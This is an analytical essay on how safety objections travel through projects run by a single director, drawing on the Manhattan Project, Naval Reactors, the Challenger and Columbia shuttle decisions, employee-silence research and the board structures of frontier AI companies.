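# Safety Dissent Inside a Single-Director Megaproject

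## What a single-director project is and how a safety objection travels through it

A single-director project is a large undertaking in which one person controls most of the budget, schedule, staffing, information flow and final decision to proceed. The usual example is the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, which the Army engineer Leslie Groves ran from September 1942. Governments and companies like the arrangement because one person can settle disputes between laboratories quickly and everybody knows who is responsible for the result.

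In a single-director project, an engineer who thinks a planned step is dangerous must usually ask for a delay from the person whose job is to prevent delays. A safety objection here means a statement by someone in the project that a planned step carries a hazard that should delay, change or stop it. Safety dissent means keeping up the objection after those in charge have disagreed with it or ignored it. People have long asked whether concentrated control of reactor and spacecraft projects makes objections rarer, or makes directors less likely to act on them. The same question now applies to frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

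### Five powers, held in different amounts

Each of the five powers affects safety. Whoever controls the budget decides which tests the project pays for, and whoever sets the schedule decides how much time there is to investigate a doubt. Control of staffing includes power over the careers of people who might raise a doubt. Control of information determines who can see enough to notice a hazard. Whoever makes the final decision can proceed despite an objection.

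Groves came close to holding all five. Within two days of taking over, he moved to acquire the project's Tennessee site and won a higher priority rating for its materials, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The historian Robert S. Norris argues that the fame of a few scientists has hidden how much the project was an industrial construction job under Army management, which was Groves's trade. In his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood* (2025), Groves wrote that the basic concept was always to keep authority and responsibility together. Yet he still had supervisors. According to doc.surf's *Military Policy Committee*, Secretary of War Henry Stimson proposed a committee of seven or nine to oversee him, and Groves successfully argued for three, saying he could keep three people well informed.

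Admiral Hyman Rickover built the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, Naval Reactors, and led it until 1982. As he left, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 (Reagan Library, 1982). Its stated purpose was to preserve the program's existing structure, so it is a fair guide to the post Rickover had created. One director heads the program in both the Navy and the Department of Energy. The director supervises reactor design, procurement, testing and refuelling, sets and enforces the safety standards, oversees the finances and has a say in who operates the plants. The term is eight years, and both departments' secretaries must agree to cut it short. A statute of December 2025, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), keeps the order in force until Congress changes the law.

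The manager of NASA's Space Shuttle program had broad formal authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA had given the program all authority over schedule, cost, flight manifest, safety, technical requirements and waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. But most of the engineers worked for NASA's field centers or for contractors, and several layers of officials ranked above the manager.

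A frontier lab's chief executive ordinarily has the day-to-day powers of any company head. The labs differ most in who could overrule or dismiss that person. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a trust run by financially disinterested trustees elects a majority of the board, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for a stock market listing. Under the same plan, a company belonging to the seven co-founders receives 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the terms as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, described the board before the listing. It had seven seats, and the trust was entitled to fill four but had left one vacant. The chief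 executive broke ties, so the vacancy could give him the deciding vote when the six sitting directors split evenly.

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, is the extreme case. Elon Musk has 85% of the votes and no one else can remove him, as Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) reported from the company's filing. Three officials responsible for public pension money, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, projected in *Letter to SpaceX re* that he would have 79% of the votes with about 42% of the equity, and also concluded that no one else could remove him.

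| | Groves, Manhattan Project | Rickover's post, Naval Reactors | Shuttle program manager, about 2003 | Chief executive of a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Directed Army contracts and construction | Oversaw procurement and finances | Ran program costs within NASA's budget | Runs spending, under a board |
| Schedule | Yes | Reactor work, but not ship operations | Yes, under pressure from above | Yes |
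| Staffing | Broad, though contractors hired most workers | Shared in choosing staff and reactor operators | Limited | Broad |
| Information | Tight: workers knew their own part | Direct supervision of the laboratories | Central on paper, patchy in practice | Broad |
| Final decision | Building and testing; the President decided on use | Reactor standards; the fleet ran the ships | Shared with senior NASA officials | Usually, unless the board steps in |
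| Who stood above | Military Policy Committee, Secretary of War, President | Chief of Naval Operations, two department secretaries | Center director, headquarters space flight office, NASA Administrator | A board; at SpaceX, in effect, Musk |

The Shuttle manager's column would have looked different in 1986, when the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that money and vital information often bypassed the program manager because project managers felt more accountable to their own centers. The commission wanted funding and work placed clearly under the manager. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* describes a group under the astronaut Robert Crippen that was to ensure the manager's authority matched the job's responsibilities. Seventeen years later, the second inquiry wanted control of technical requirements and waivers removed from the program altogether.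 "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," the board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported.

The two inquiries contradict each other less than they seem to. The 1986 commission had also asked for a safety office independent of the programs, with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give its head that authority, and safety staff still depended on the programs for funds. So the manager's position grew stronger without the independent check meant to accompany it. A weak director can also be a hazard, because a warning may be passed between offices without reaching anyone able to act on it.

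How concentrated a project's authority looks also depends on where one draws the project's boundary. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board praised Naval Reactors for separating technical authority from program management, even though a single person there was responsible for design, safety standards and finances. That person was an outside check for a submarine captain but the director for an engineer in the reactor program.

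### The path of an objection

A safety objection can be stopped or dropped at several points between a hazard and a decision. It helps to divide this path into six stages because the director can influence the outcome in a different way at each.

1. Someone notices the hazard. The director pays for the inspections and tests that bring hazards to light, and decides how much of the system each person may see. Groves wanted every worker to understand his own part, "that, and nothing more", a practice known as compartmentalization. It protects secrets, and it also means that a worker may handle something dangerous without knowing what makes it so. Thrift can have a similar effect: the Shuttle program cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half.

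2. That person speaks. A director can ask for disagreement and protect those who offer it. A director can also announce the conclusion before the analysis is in, after which anyone with doubts has to contradict the boss as well as describe a problem.

3. Managers relay the objection upward. Each layer shortens what it receives. During Columbia's last flight a 40-minute engineering briefing on damage to the shuttle became a three-minute item by the time it reached the managers in charge. The director can set up a dissent channel, a formal route that obliges someone to receive, record and answer an objection, or can leave the screening to subordinates who have dates of their own to meet.

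4. Someone weighs it. The director often picks the judge and pays the judge's staff. Before the Challenger accident, the Presidential Commission found, most safety organizations at the Kennedy Space Center reported to supervisors responsible for the very processing work under review. By 2003 Shuttle managers were buying safety services from the centers, so that a program's funding settled how much scrutiny it received. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the center, the program and headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

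5. The director acts on the objection or refuses it. Acting may mean a delay, a redesign or one more test. A refusal can come with written reasons that others may later examine, or it can take the form of silence. If somebody else has a veto, the director's refusal does not end the matter. A task force proposed such a veto for the Shuttle in 2002, in the form of three "keys" to flight certification, one of them in the hands of an independent safety office.

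6. After a refusal, the person can drop the matter, keep pressing, go outside the chain of command or leave. The director influences this stage through confidentiality terms, secrecy rules and the treatment of earlier objectors. Much also depends on the bottom row of the table. An Anthropic employee who goes over the chief executive's head can at least look for directors whom the chief executive did not choose. At SpaceX the same climb leads back to Musk.

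Stages that each work fairly well can still add up to a poor system. Suppose that each of the first five works four times in five, and that they fail independently. Then only about a third of hazards lead to action (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In a single-director project the failures are probably not independent. If staff come to believe that the director dislikes bad news, engineers speak up less, managers shorten objections more, and reviewers more often resolve doubts in favor of the schedule. A director who badly wants to hear about problems can likewise improve every stage at once. Concentrating authority therefore makes safety depend more on one person's attitude, whether that attitude helps or harms.

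What the director sees also depends on the stage at which an objection fails. If nobody noticed the problem or nobody spoke up, the project looks free of problems to the director.

### Safety objections and moral or political ones

People may object to a step because it could go wrong or because of what would follow if it succeeded. In the Manhattan Project, a warning that a plant was storing too much enriched uranium in one place was a safety objection. The petition that Leo Szilard and other project scientists signed in July 1945, about the use of the bomb against Japan, was a moral and political objection that would have applied even if every plant had been safe.

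Safety and moral objections call for different kinds of answers. A measurement or a redesign can settle a dispute over stored uranium, but no test could have answered the petition, and a project engineer has no special authority on the use of a weapon. A fair director might therefore give a safety objection a technical reply and refer a moral one to an elected government or a board. But the distinction also lets a director dismiss an inconvenient warning by calling it political. Some objections are both technical and moral. A researcher who holds that no one yet knows how to control a planned AI system is making a technical claim, but if the claim is right, it may imply that the company should not build the system at all.

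### Burden of proof, false go and false hold

When the evidence is unclear, much depends on whether the burden of proof is to show that a step is safe before it goes ahead or that it is unsafe before anyone stops it.

Suppose a family is about to drive over a mountain pass when a passenger hears a faint grinding from the brakes. If the driver's rule is to set off unless somebody can show a fault, the passenger has to find one, probably at the roadside and without tools. If the rule is to stay until a garage has cleared the car, the driver has to get it cleared. The family may drive and the brakes may fail, which is a false go (proceeding when the step is unsafe). Or they may lose a day of their holiday when the noise was only a pebble in the wheel, which is a false hold (stopping when the step is safe).

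Let *p* be the chance that the brakes are bad, *G* the harm from a false go and *H* the harm from a false hold. Waiting is the better choice when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means when *p* is greater than *H*/(*G* + *H*). If a crash is 999 times as bad as a lost day, the family should wait whenever the chance of bad brakes is above one in a thousand. This is the argument for requiring proof of safety where failure would be catastrophic. But a director has to deal with a missed date the same week, while much of the harm from an accident falls on others, so even a decent director's private threshold may be far higher than the one the crew or the public would choose.

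The strict rule, which requires proof of safety, also causes problems, because nobody can prove a complicated machine safe beyond doubt. The Shuttle program listed 5,396 hazards. For 4,222 of them, a failure would destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of those had waivers. When a project cannot meet a standard, it tends to grant many exceptions, which gives the real power to the person who approves them.

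The burden of proof is also harder to meet for someone who lacks the means to gather evidence, so whoever controls the budget and information can decide an argument before anyone weighs it. Columbia's engineers wanted pictures of the orbiter in flight to see whether debris had damaged it. Program managers refused the request but still expected the engineers to demonstrate a danger, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called an inversion of the burden of proof.

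### Why case histories mislead

Most knowledge of safety dissent comes from disasters. The Columbia board spent seven months investigating a single flight. The Shuttle had flown 112 times before that, but no board gave the same scrutiny to a launch that went well because a manager had listened to a worried engineer. Such successes are poorly documented, as are objections that turned out to be wrong.

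An invented example shows how much this can distort the picture. Suppose that engineers object to 100 planned steps, that they are right about 10, and that the director overrules them every time. Ten accidents follow. Investigators find an ignored warning behind each one, and readers conclude that the director should have listened. They may be right, but listening every time would also have caused 90 false holds, which don't appear in accident reports. Whether preventing the ten accidents would have justified those holds depends on the costs *G* and *H*, and disaster reports rarely give *H*.

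Hindsight adds to the problem because a warning stands out more once people know it came true. The Columbia board heard a talk on hindsight bias from the researcher David Woods and conceded that it was describing the danger of foam debris "in hindsight". Before the accident, damage to the heat shield was one of more than five thousand worries on a list.

Documents written before an accident offer some protection against hindsight bias. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that NASA's safety offices got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. A review team again questioned their independence in 1999, after several close calls. Both warnings came before the Columbia accident, so knowledge of it could not have influenced them. But a 1996 review by NASA's own safety advisory panel concluded that a big change in Shuttle contracting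 had not created unacceptable risks. An account that quotes the two warnings and omits this reassurance is still using hindsight to select its evidence.

Good safety records also need careful interpretation. The Columbia board chose Naval Reactors as a model partly because it had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. But an organization chosen for its success will differ from a failed one in many ways, and the comparison alone cannot show which of them mattered. The board also had launch failure rates, which were 2.9% for Air Force rockets independently verified by the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research center, and 14.6% for commercial launches. These rates are better evidence than a single disaster because they account for successful launches too, though the Air Force and commercial operators may well have differed in their rockets and budgets as well as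 in who checked them.

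## Why people do or do not speak up to a powerful leader

An engineer who notices a hazard must decide whether to mention it. In the simplest model, she speaks up when *pV* > *C*, where *p* is the chance that someone heeds her, *V* is the value she places on preventing the harm, and *C* is the personal penalty for speaking. *V* includes everything she cares about, from the lives of a crew to her own conscience. *C* may be a lost promotion or an awkward month with nearby colleagues.

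### A worked example

Suppose *V* is 100 and *C* is 20. The engineer then needs more than a 20% chance that the director will act on her objection. If the director acts on only 10% of objections, she gains 10 on average by speaking up and loses 20, so she keeps quiet.

Now suppose the project appoints an independent recipient for objections, who heeds 15% of them. That rate alone would still leave her silent. But the chance that both people ignore her is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, so the chance that at least one heeds her is 0.235. Speaking is now worth 23.5, which is enough for her to speak up.

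The margin is small, and it depends on the recipient actually being independent. If the recipient asks for the director's view first, and ends up heeding whatever the director would have heeded plus a few more concerns, the combined chance of being heeded is only 0.15. The recipient also needs enough power to get something changed, because listening alone does not prevent accidents. If the director resents people who go to the recipient, and this adds more than 3.5 to what the engineer loses by going, she goes back to saying nothing.

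An engineer who doubts that a hazard is real also has less reason to speak up. If she thinks there is an even chance that it is real, she should halve the value of speaking to 50, and she then needs a 0.4 chance of success for speaking to be worthwhile. Under this model, vague early worries are the first to go unreported, and these are often the cheapest to investigate.

Staff also differ in what they risk. If what people stand to lose by speaking up is spread evenly from 0 to 40 across a workforce, a quarter of those who see the hazard will take it to the director alone, and about 59% will speak once the recipient is in place. The quarter who speak to an unreceptive director are those with the least to lose, such as people close to retirement or already known for complaining. A director who hears only from them may decide that objections come from cranks and heed even fewer of them.

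### What people keep to themselves

Interviews suggest that both sides of the inequality matter to employees. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees taking part-time MBA classes at a large city university. Of the 40, 34 had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought important, and about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

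People could give several reasons for having kept quiet. Of those asked, 30% feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", 27.5% feared damaging relationships they relied on, and 22.5% feared retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion. These are all personal harms. But a quarter said that speaking would make no difference, which is a judgment about *p*. Almost a third cited their own lack of experience or rank.

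A rule against retaliation addresses only part of the problem. A company can forbid managers to dismiss an employee who objects, but it can't stop colleagues from finding her tiresome. The rule also doesn't help employees who stay silent because they expect the boss to acknowledge the concern and change nothing. Milliken and colleagues argue that being labelled difficult causes much of the harm, because a person with that reputation loses the cooperation needed to do the job and then starts to look incompetent as well.

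Deciding whether to speak up has been compared to weighing the expected harms and benefits, but fear distorts the judgment. Frightened people more readily remember things that fit their fear, and so may overestimate the danger. Employees also pick up such beliefs from one another. Of 34 employees who felt unable to raise an issue, 26 thought that colleagues knew about it and felt just as unable to raise it. A director who has never punished anyone may still face a silent staff, if people brought their expectations from a previous job or heard one bad story about somebody else.

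The 85% in the study are people who had kept quiet at least once, so the figure doesn't measure how many hazards go unreported. Many of them worked in finance, consulting or advertising. They commonly kept quiet about things like a colleague's incompetence or unequal pay, and the study had no category for physical danger. One finding does seem likely to apply to engineers. Most of those who could speak about some issues but not others said they could raise problems with a particular task, but found it harder to raise wider questions about the organization. If so, an engineer would report a leaking valve fairly readily but hesitate to say that the schedule leaves no time to test valves.

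Some silence involves little conscious weighing at all. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted. They began with interviews in a large corporation and used surveys to see whether the same beliefs turned up elsewhere and helped to predict silence. They identified five:

- the boss will take criticism of a practice as criticism of the boss
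- one needs solid data or a solution before speaking
- one should not go over the boss's head
- one should not embarrass the boss in public
- speaking up harms careers

People who hold these beliefs may not feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* reports from the study that speaking can simply seem "wrong or out of place".

The belief that one needs solid data before speaking up is the one most likely to trouble a technical project. Engineers rightly respect evidence, but an engineer who waits for proof before mentioning a doubt is demanding it of herself before any manager does. The Columbia engineers did ask for pictures, but someone with the same worry and a stricter standard of evidence might not have. The belief that it is wrong to go over the boss's head matters more where one person holds most of the authority, because having someone independent to receive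 concerns doesn't help people who think it improper to approach that person.

Researchers use the term psychological safety for the belief that one can admit a mistake or raise a problem without being humiliated or punished. In the model, it corresponds to a low *C*. It is less informative about *p*, because a team can treat people well when they raise problems and still ignore what they say.

### What power does to the leader

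Power may change how leaders behave. In *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, Tost, Gino and Larrick (2013) ran three experiments in which teams had to pool information held by different members. Before the task, some leaders wrote a few sentences about a time when they had power over another person. Others wrote about a trip to the supermarket or wrote nothing. Teammates later estimated how much of the time their leader had talked.

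| Task | Teams compared | Leader's share of the talk, primed with power / comparison | Team result, primed with power / comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated climb of Everest | 20 | 33% / 19% | 59% / 76% of goals reached |
| Murder mystery, leader with a formal title | 24 | 42% / 33% | 3 of 12 / 9 of 12 correct |
| Choice of a finance chief, leader given no reminder | 18 | 35% / 24% | 0 of 9 / 5 of 9 correct |

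In each experiment, leaders primed to feel powerful took 9 to 14 percentage points more of the conversation than the comparison leaders, who took roughly an equal share for a team of that size. The primed leaders' teams did worse, and in the murder mystery their members learned fewer of the clues that only a teammate held.

Two variations are more relevant here than the main result. In the first, another 24 teams tried to solve the murder with no one wearing the "LEADER" name tag. The writing exercise made little difference, with 6 of 11 teams in one group and 8 of 13 in the other finding the culprit. Teammates still found the people who had written about power slightly more domineering, but they seem to have given way only when that person had a title. In the second variation, some leaders in the hiring task also read a short note saying that every member had something unique to contribute.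 Among leaders who read the note, those primed to feel powerful talked about as much as the others, and at least half the teams in both groups chose the right candidate.

If that last result held on real projects, it would be very good news, because a reminder takes almost no effort. But the groups were small, and the test of whether the reminder changed the effect on correct answers fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.08). The effect on talking in the Everest task is also suspiciously large. The two groups of leaders differed by about 2.8 standard deviations, more than the difference in height between men and women, after a few sentences written the day before.

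Harvard revoked the tenure of Francesca Gino, a co-author of the leadership paper, in May 2025, GBH News reported in *In extremely rare move Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). A business school investigation had found that she committed academic misconduct, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Gino tenure revoked*. Gino maintains her innocence, Poets&Quants reported in *After losing tenure Francesca Gino maintains her innocence* (2025). The leadership paper is not among the four in which the blog Data Colada alleged fraud. But Many Co-Authors, a project that asked Gino's collaborators where the data in their joint papers came from, lists the data for all three of the paper's experiments as hers. The project did not check the answers it received. It seems best to treat the paper as a plausible account of how power might silence a team, and not to base any conclusion on its numbers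 alone.

NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in many industries, all conducted by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan. They found that people who feel powerless are more likely to withhold concerns. The effect was significantly smaller when employees saw their supervisor as open to input, according to IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?*. A single-director project can hardly avoid a large difference in power, but the finding suggests that this need not silence people if they believe the director wants to hear from them. The surveys cannot rule out that talkative employees come to see their supervisors as more open.

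The content of a message may matter too. Burris (2012), in research on restaurant managers summarized in the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*, distinguished comments meant to change accepted policies or practices from comments meant to defend them. Nearly every safety objection is the first kind, since it asks someone to change or stop a plan. A manager who welcomes comments in support of a plan may not welcome a safety objection.

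None of these samples closely resembles the staff of a reactor program or a frontier lab. The healthcare workers come closest, because they are trained people whose silence can injure someone. Expertise could make people more or less likely to speak up. Experts are more likely to be sure that a hazard is real, which gives them more reason to speak, and technical argument is a normal part of their job. But specialists in naval reactors may have only one possible employer, so a damaged reputation would hurt them more than it would hurt staff whose skills several companies want.

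### More summits and more deaths

Anicich, Swaab and Galinsky (2015), in *Hierarchical cultural values predict success and fatality in high-stakes teams*, looked for the effects of hierarchy outside the laboratory, in teams whose mistakes can kill. They analyzed records of 30,625 climbers from 56 countries on 5,104 Himalayan expeditions. Expeditions from countries with more hierarchical cultures, where people more readily accept unequal power and defer to those above them, got more climbers to the summit, but also had more climbers die.

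These records are valuable because they include both summits and deaths, while most accident research counts only deaths. In terms of the brake example, the hierarchical teams appear to have made fewer false holds and more false goes. Whether that was a good trade depends on how much one values a summit compared with a life, and most people would value the life more.

The researchers also asked expert climbers from 27 countries what they would expect of a hierarchical team. The climbers expected better coordination, but less psychological safety and less information sharing. This fits the idea that people on such teams see danger and say nothing, but it is only evidence of what climbers believe. The expedition records do not show who noticed a coming storm and kept quiet.

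How the groups worked probably helps explain the pattern. According to INSEAD's *Power hierarchy high pressure situations*, the analysis accounted for environmental conditions, attitudes to risk, features of the expeditions and the countries, and other cultural values. The effects also appeared only in group expeditions. If climbers from hierarchical countries were merely bolder or better equipped, one would expect solo climbers to show the same pattern. Silence need not have been the cause, though, because a team that obeys an order to keep climbing will reach more summits and suffer more accidents even if everyone has spoken freely first.

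National culture can only partly stand in for the authority of a single director. It describes how readily members defer but doesn't measure how much power a particular leader holds. The Himalayan study gives each expedition its country's score, although an expedition from a hierarchical country might have a leader who consults everyone, and one from an egalitarian country might have a tyrant. The name-tag experiment tentatively suggests that a domineering leader does harm mainly when others defer. If so, the Himalayan records provide evidence about deference but leave out the concentration of power in one person.

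Unlike most directors, expedition leaders also usually share the danger. A leader who ignores an avalanche warning may die as a result, a risk that a program manager does not face when ignoring a warning about a spacecraft. Directors might therefore be more tempted than climbers to proceed, though they also have more time to think and do not have to decide at 8,000 meters. A closer test would compare expeditions from the same country whose leaders had different powers, such as those in which any member could order a retreat and those in which only the leader could.

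## How warnings are lost on the way up: Challenger and Columbia

An engineer who decides to speak up usually tells a supervisor, who must then decide whether to tell anyone else. Suppose a warning must pass through four managers to reach the director, and each passes it on with probability 0.8. It reaches the director only 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41), even though no manager is very careless. The director also learns little from hearing nothing. If one launch in ten prompts a serious warning, a director who hears nothing should still think there is about a 6% chance that this launch prompted one.

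A separate direct line to the director helps a great deal. Admiral Rickover, for example, had staff write to him personally. If the line works 70% of the time and fails independently of the managers, both routes fail in about 18% of cases (0.59 × 0.30), so the director hears 82% of warnings. If the director then hears nothing, the estimate falls to about 2%.

The gain shrinks if both routes depend on the same people. If both end with one deputy who drops a fifth of the warnings, the director hears at most 80% of them, however good the rest of the direct line is. The direct line adds nothing if the people running it ask the managers whether each warning is serious and drop the ones the managers have already dismissed. The director then hears only 41% of warnings, the same as without the line.

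People change warnings as they relay them, but these sums count only whether a warning arrives. "We recommend against launching" can become "they had a concern, and we settled it". That may be worse than silence, because whoever hears the second version believes they know what happened.

### The night before Challenger

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters in segments and sealed the joints with rubber O-rings.

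NASA's launch reviews had four levels. Contractors such as Thiokol were at the bottom, and project managers at NASA's field centers were above them. At the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, these managers included Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, and his boss, Stanley Reinartz. Arnold Aldrich, the Shuttle program manager in Houston, was at the third level, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, was at the top.

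The O-rings had caused worry for some time. In a memo reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned that without a team dedicated to the joint, the company was "in jeopardy of losing a flight". After an O-ring eroded badly in 1985, Mulloy placed a launch constraint, a formal bar to flying, on later flights and then waived it six times in a row. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers.

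The commission reconstructed the evening of 27 January from the testimony of those involved, who agreed more about the order of events than about what people had meant. That afternoon, Thiokol's engineers learned that the next morning would be far colder than any previous launch. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). They raised this with Marshall in a first call at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time. Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. Reinartz, on the same call, thought Thiokol was only raising questions that needed looking into. He confirmed to the commission that he had decided not to take the matter to Aldrich.

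The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. The engineers relied heavily on evidence from a January 1985 launch, when the O-rings had been at 53°F, the coldest so far. Boisjoly had inspected those boosters and found jet-black grease between the O-rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one. Cold rubber is stiffer and slower to seal. Boisjoly compared sealing a joint with it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Someone pointed out that a launch at 75°F had also left soot between the O-rings. Boisjoly replied that the cold launch had left much more. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and that he had been trying to get the necessary test data since October.

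Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programs, supported him. The managers at Marshall objected strongly. George Hardy, a senior engineering official there, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy argued that the second O-ring would hold if the first sealed slowly. He also complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without such a rule, and that it might ground the Shuttle until April.

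Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, but they talked for about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, Thompson with a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly with photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they weren't persuading anyone. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favor of launching. Jerry Mason, the senior executive present, said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth executive then decided among themselves. They reasoned that an O-ring could erode three times as much as the worst case so far and still seal, and that the second ring would be in position if the first failed.

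At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up. Boisjoly told the commission that he had already had his say and that managers had a right to decide.

Lund's explanation for changing his mind is probably the most useful testimony. He said Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening it was trying to prove that it wasn't, and it couldn't. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer. Mason said Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him.

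Mulloy spoke to Aldrich by phone about half an hour after the reversal. He said that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes because of rough seas, but did not mention the O-ring argument, which he considered settled and a matter for his own level. At 5 a.m. he and Reinartz told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that the discussion had resolved it. Lucas was outside the launch decision chain and told nobody above him.

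Four senior officials testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections before the launch: Moore, Aldrich, the launch director Gene Thomas, and the director of the Kennedy Space Center. The commission thought it highly unlikely that NASA would have launched if the decision-makers had known all the facts. However, officials' claims after a disaster that they would have stopped it are not the most reliable evidence, and Aldrich's response to a different warning that morning gives some reason to doubt the commission's conclusion.

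The second warning concerned ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the orbiter (the winged part of the Shuttle that carries the crew), feared that the ice might damage its heat shield. At a 9 a.m. meeting, Rockwell's managers told Aldrich directly that they could not assure him it was safe to fly. NASA's own engineers thought the ice would miss the orbiter. Aldrich took Rockwell's statement as a reservation, not a request to stop, and approved the launch. The ice did not cause the accident. The commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous but still found the decision questionable, because NASA again seemed to want proof of danger. Since this warning reached Aldrich directly, passing warnings up more reliably might not have saved Challenger by itself.

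### Three requests for a picture

Foam from Columbia's fuel tank struck its left wing 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but couldn't see what it had done to the wing. Pictures from military telescopes or satellites might have shown the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced three separate requests for such pictures. All three failed on 22 January, when Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team responsible for decisions during the flight, stopped the effort.

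| Date of request | Who asked whom | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, head of the group reviewing launch film, asked Wayne Hale, a Shuttle manager | Hale called a military contact five days later, and Ham cancelled the effort |
| 21 January | Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, asked Lambert Austin, a Shuttle manager in Houston | Austin asked the military what it would take, and the same cancellation ended his inquiry |
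| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the engineers analyzing the strike, emailed his manager, Paul Shack | Shack wrote back that the Shuttle program was not asking for outside help |

NASA withdrew its request for military pictures of the wing within 90 minutes of making it. In that time, Ham tried to find out who had a "requirement" for the pictures. She asked several managers, who all said they had none. She did not ask the engineers analyzing the strike, and later said she hadn't known they wanted pictures. She also worried that turning the orbiter to photograph the wing would interrupt its science experiments. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance needed to know how good the pictures might be.

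The engineers took the cancellation as a reply to their own request and tried to work out what would count as a "mandatory" need, which was hard to show without the pictures. Rocha wrote an email that called the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible" and recalled the NASA safety posters telling staff to say so if something wasn't safe. He printed the email and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He told investigators that he did not want to bypass the chain of command. The day after he wrote the email, a colleague in mission operations offered to pursue the pictures through her own office. Rocha declined because he expected the same managers to make the final decision.

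NASA did have a separate safety organization that might have served as a direct line. On the day of the cancellation, a manager from its headquarters office raised the pictures with Bryan O'Connor, NASA's highest-ranking safety official. O'Connor said he would defer to Shuttle management. The second route therefore depended on the first, which is the failure in the arithmetic above.

The engineers' message had also become weaker. They had estimated the damage with a mathematical model called Crater, which earlier engineers had tested on debris no larger than three cubic inches. The foam was about 400 times that size. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-shield tiles, but the engineers discounted the result because the model had overestimated damage in tests with small debris. On 24 January they reported that their analysis did not show a threat to the flight, but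 stressed that it was very uncertain. A manager relayed the conclusion to Ham's team orally, without the charts. He mentioned the uncertainty, but nobody asked a technical question about it, and the official minutes omitted the foam strike. By 27 January Rocha and his colleagues had all agreed that there was no safety issue, although most of them still wanted the pictures. Managers therefore did not simply overrule engineers who knew that the wing was broken.

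Managers believed they could do nothing about serious damage anyway. After the accident, NASA studied whether it could have saved the crew. It rated a repair in orbit as high risk, but found a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, challenging but feasible. The crew could have made their air last until 15 February, and NASA could have had Atlantis ready by 10 February if nothing went wrong. For that rescue, managers would have had to establish before 22 January that the damage was potentially catastrophic. When Ham cancelled the request, it was nearly too late for a rescue. Hale's five-day wait before calling the military may therefore have mattered as much as the cancellation, though it gets far less attention.

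### One office for cost, schedule and exceptions

The board did not think replacing Ham and her colleagues would solve the problem. The Shuttle program controlled waivers as well as cost and schedule, so its manager had to weigh safety against a budget and a launch date. Safety advisers who depended on the program faced the same pressures.

Under the Shuttle's design rules, for example, no debris was supposed to hit the orbiter, yet foam had been hitting it for two decades. After each strike, the program could fix the problem, which would take time and money right away, or find a reason to accept it. A large piece had come off the same area of the tank in October 2002, and managers approved the next launch without a fix. They had a Space Station crew to bring home, and NASA headquarters wanted a new section of the station in orbit by 19 February 2004. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation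 Board, the schedule had no slack left by December 2002.

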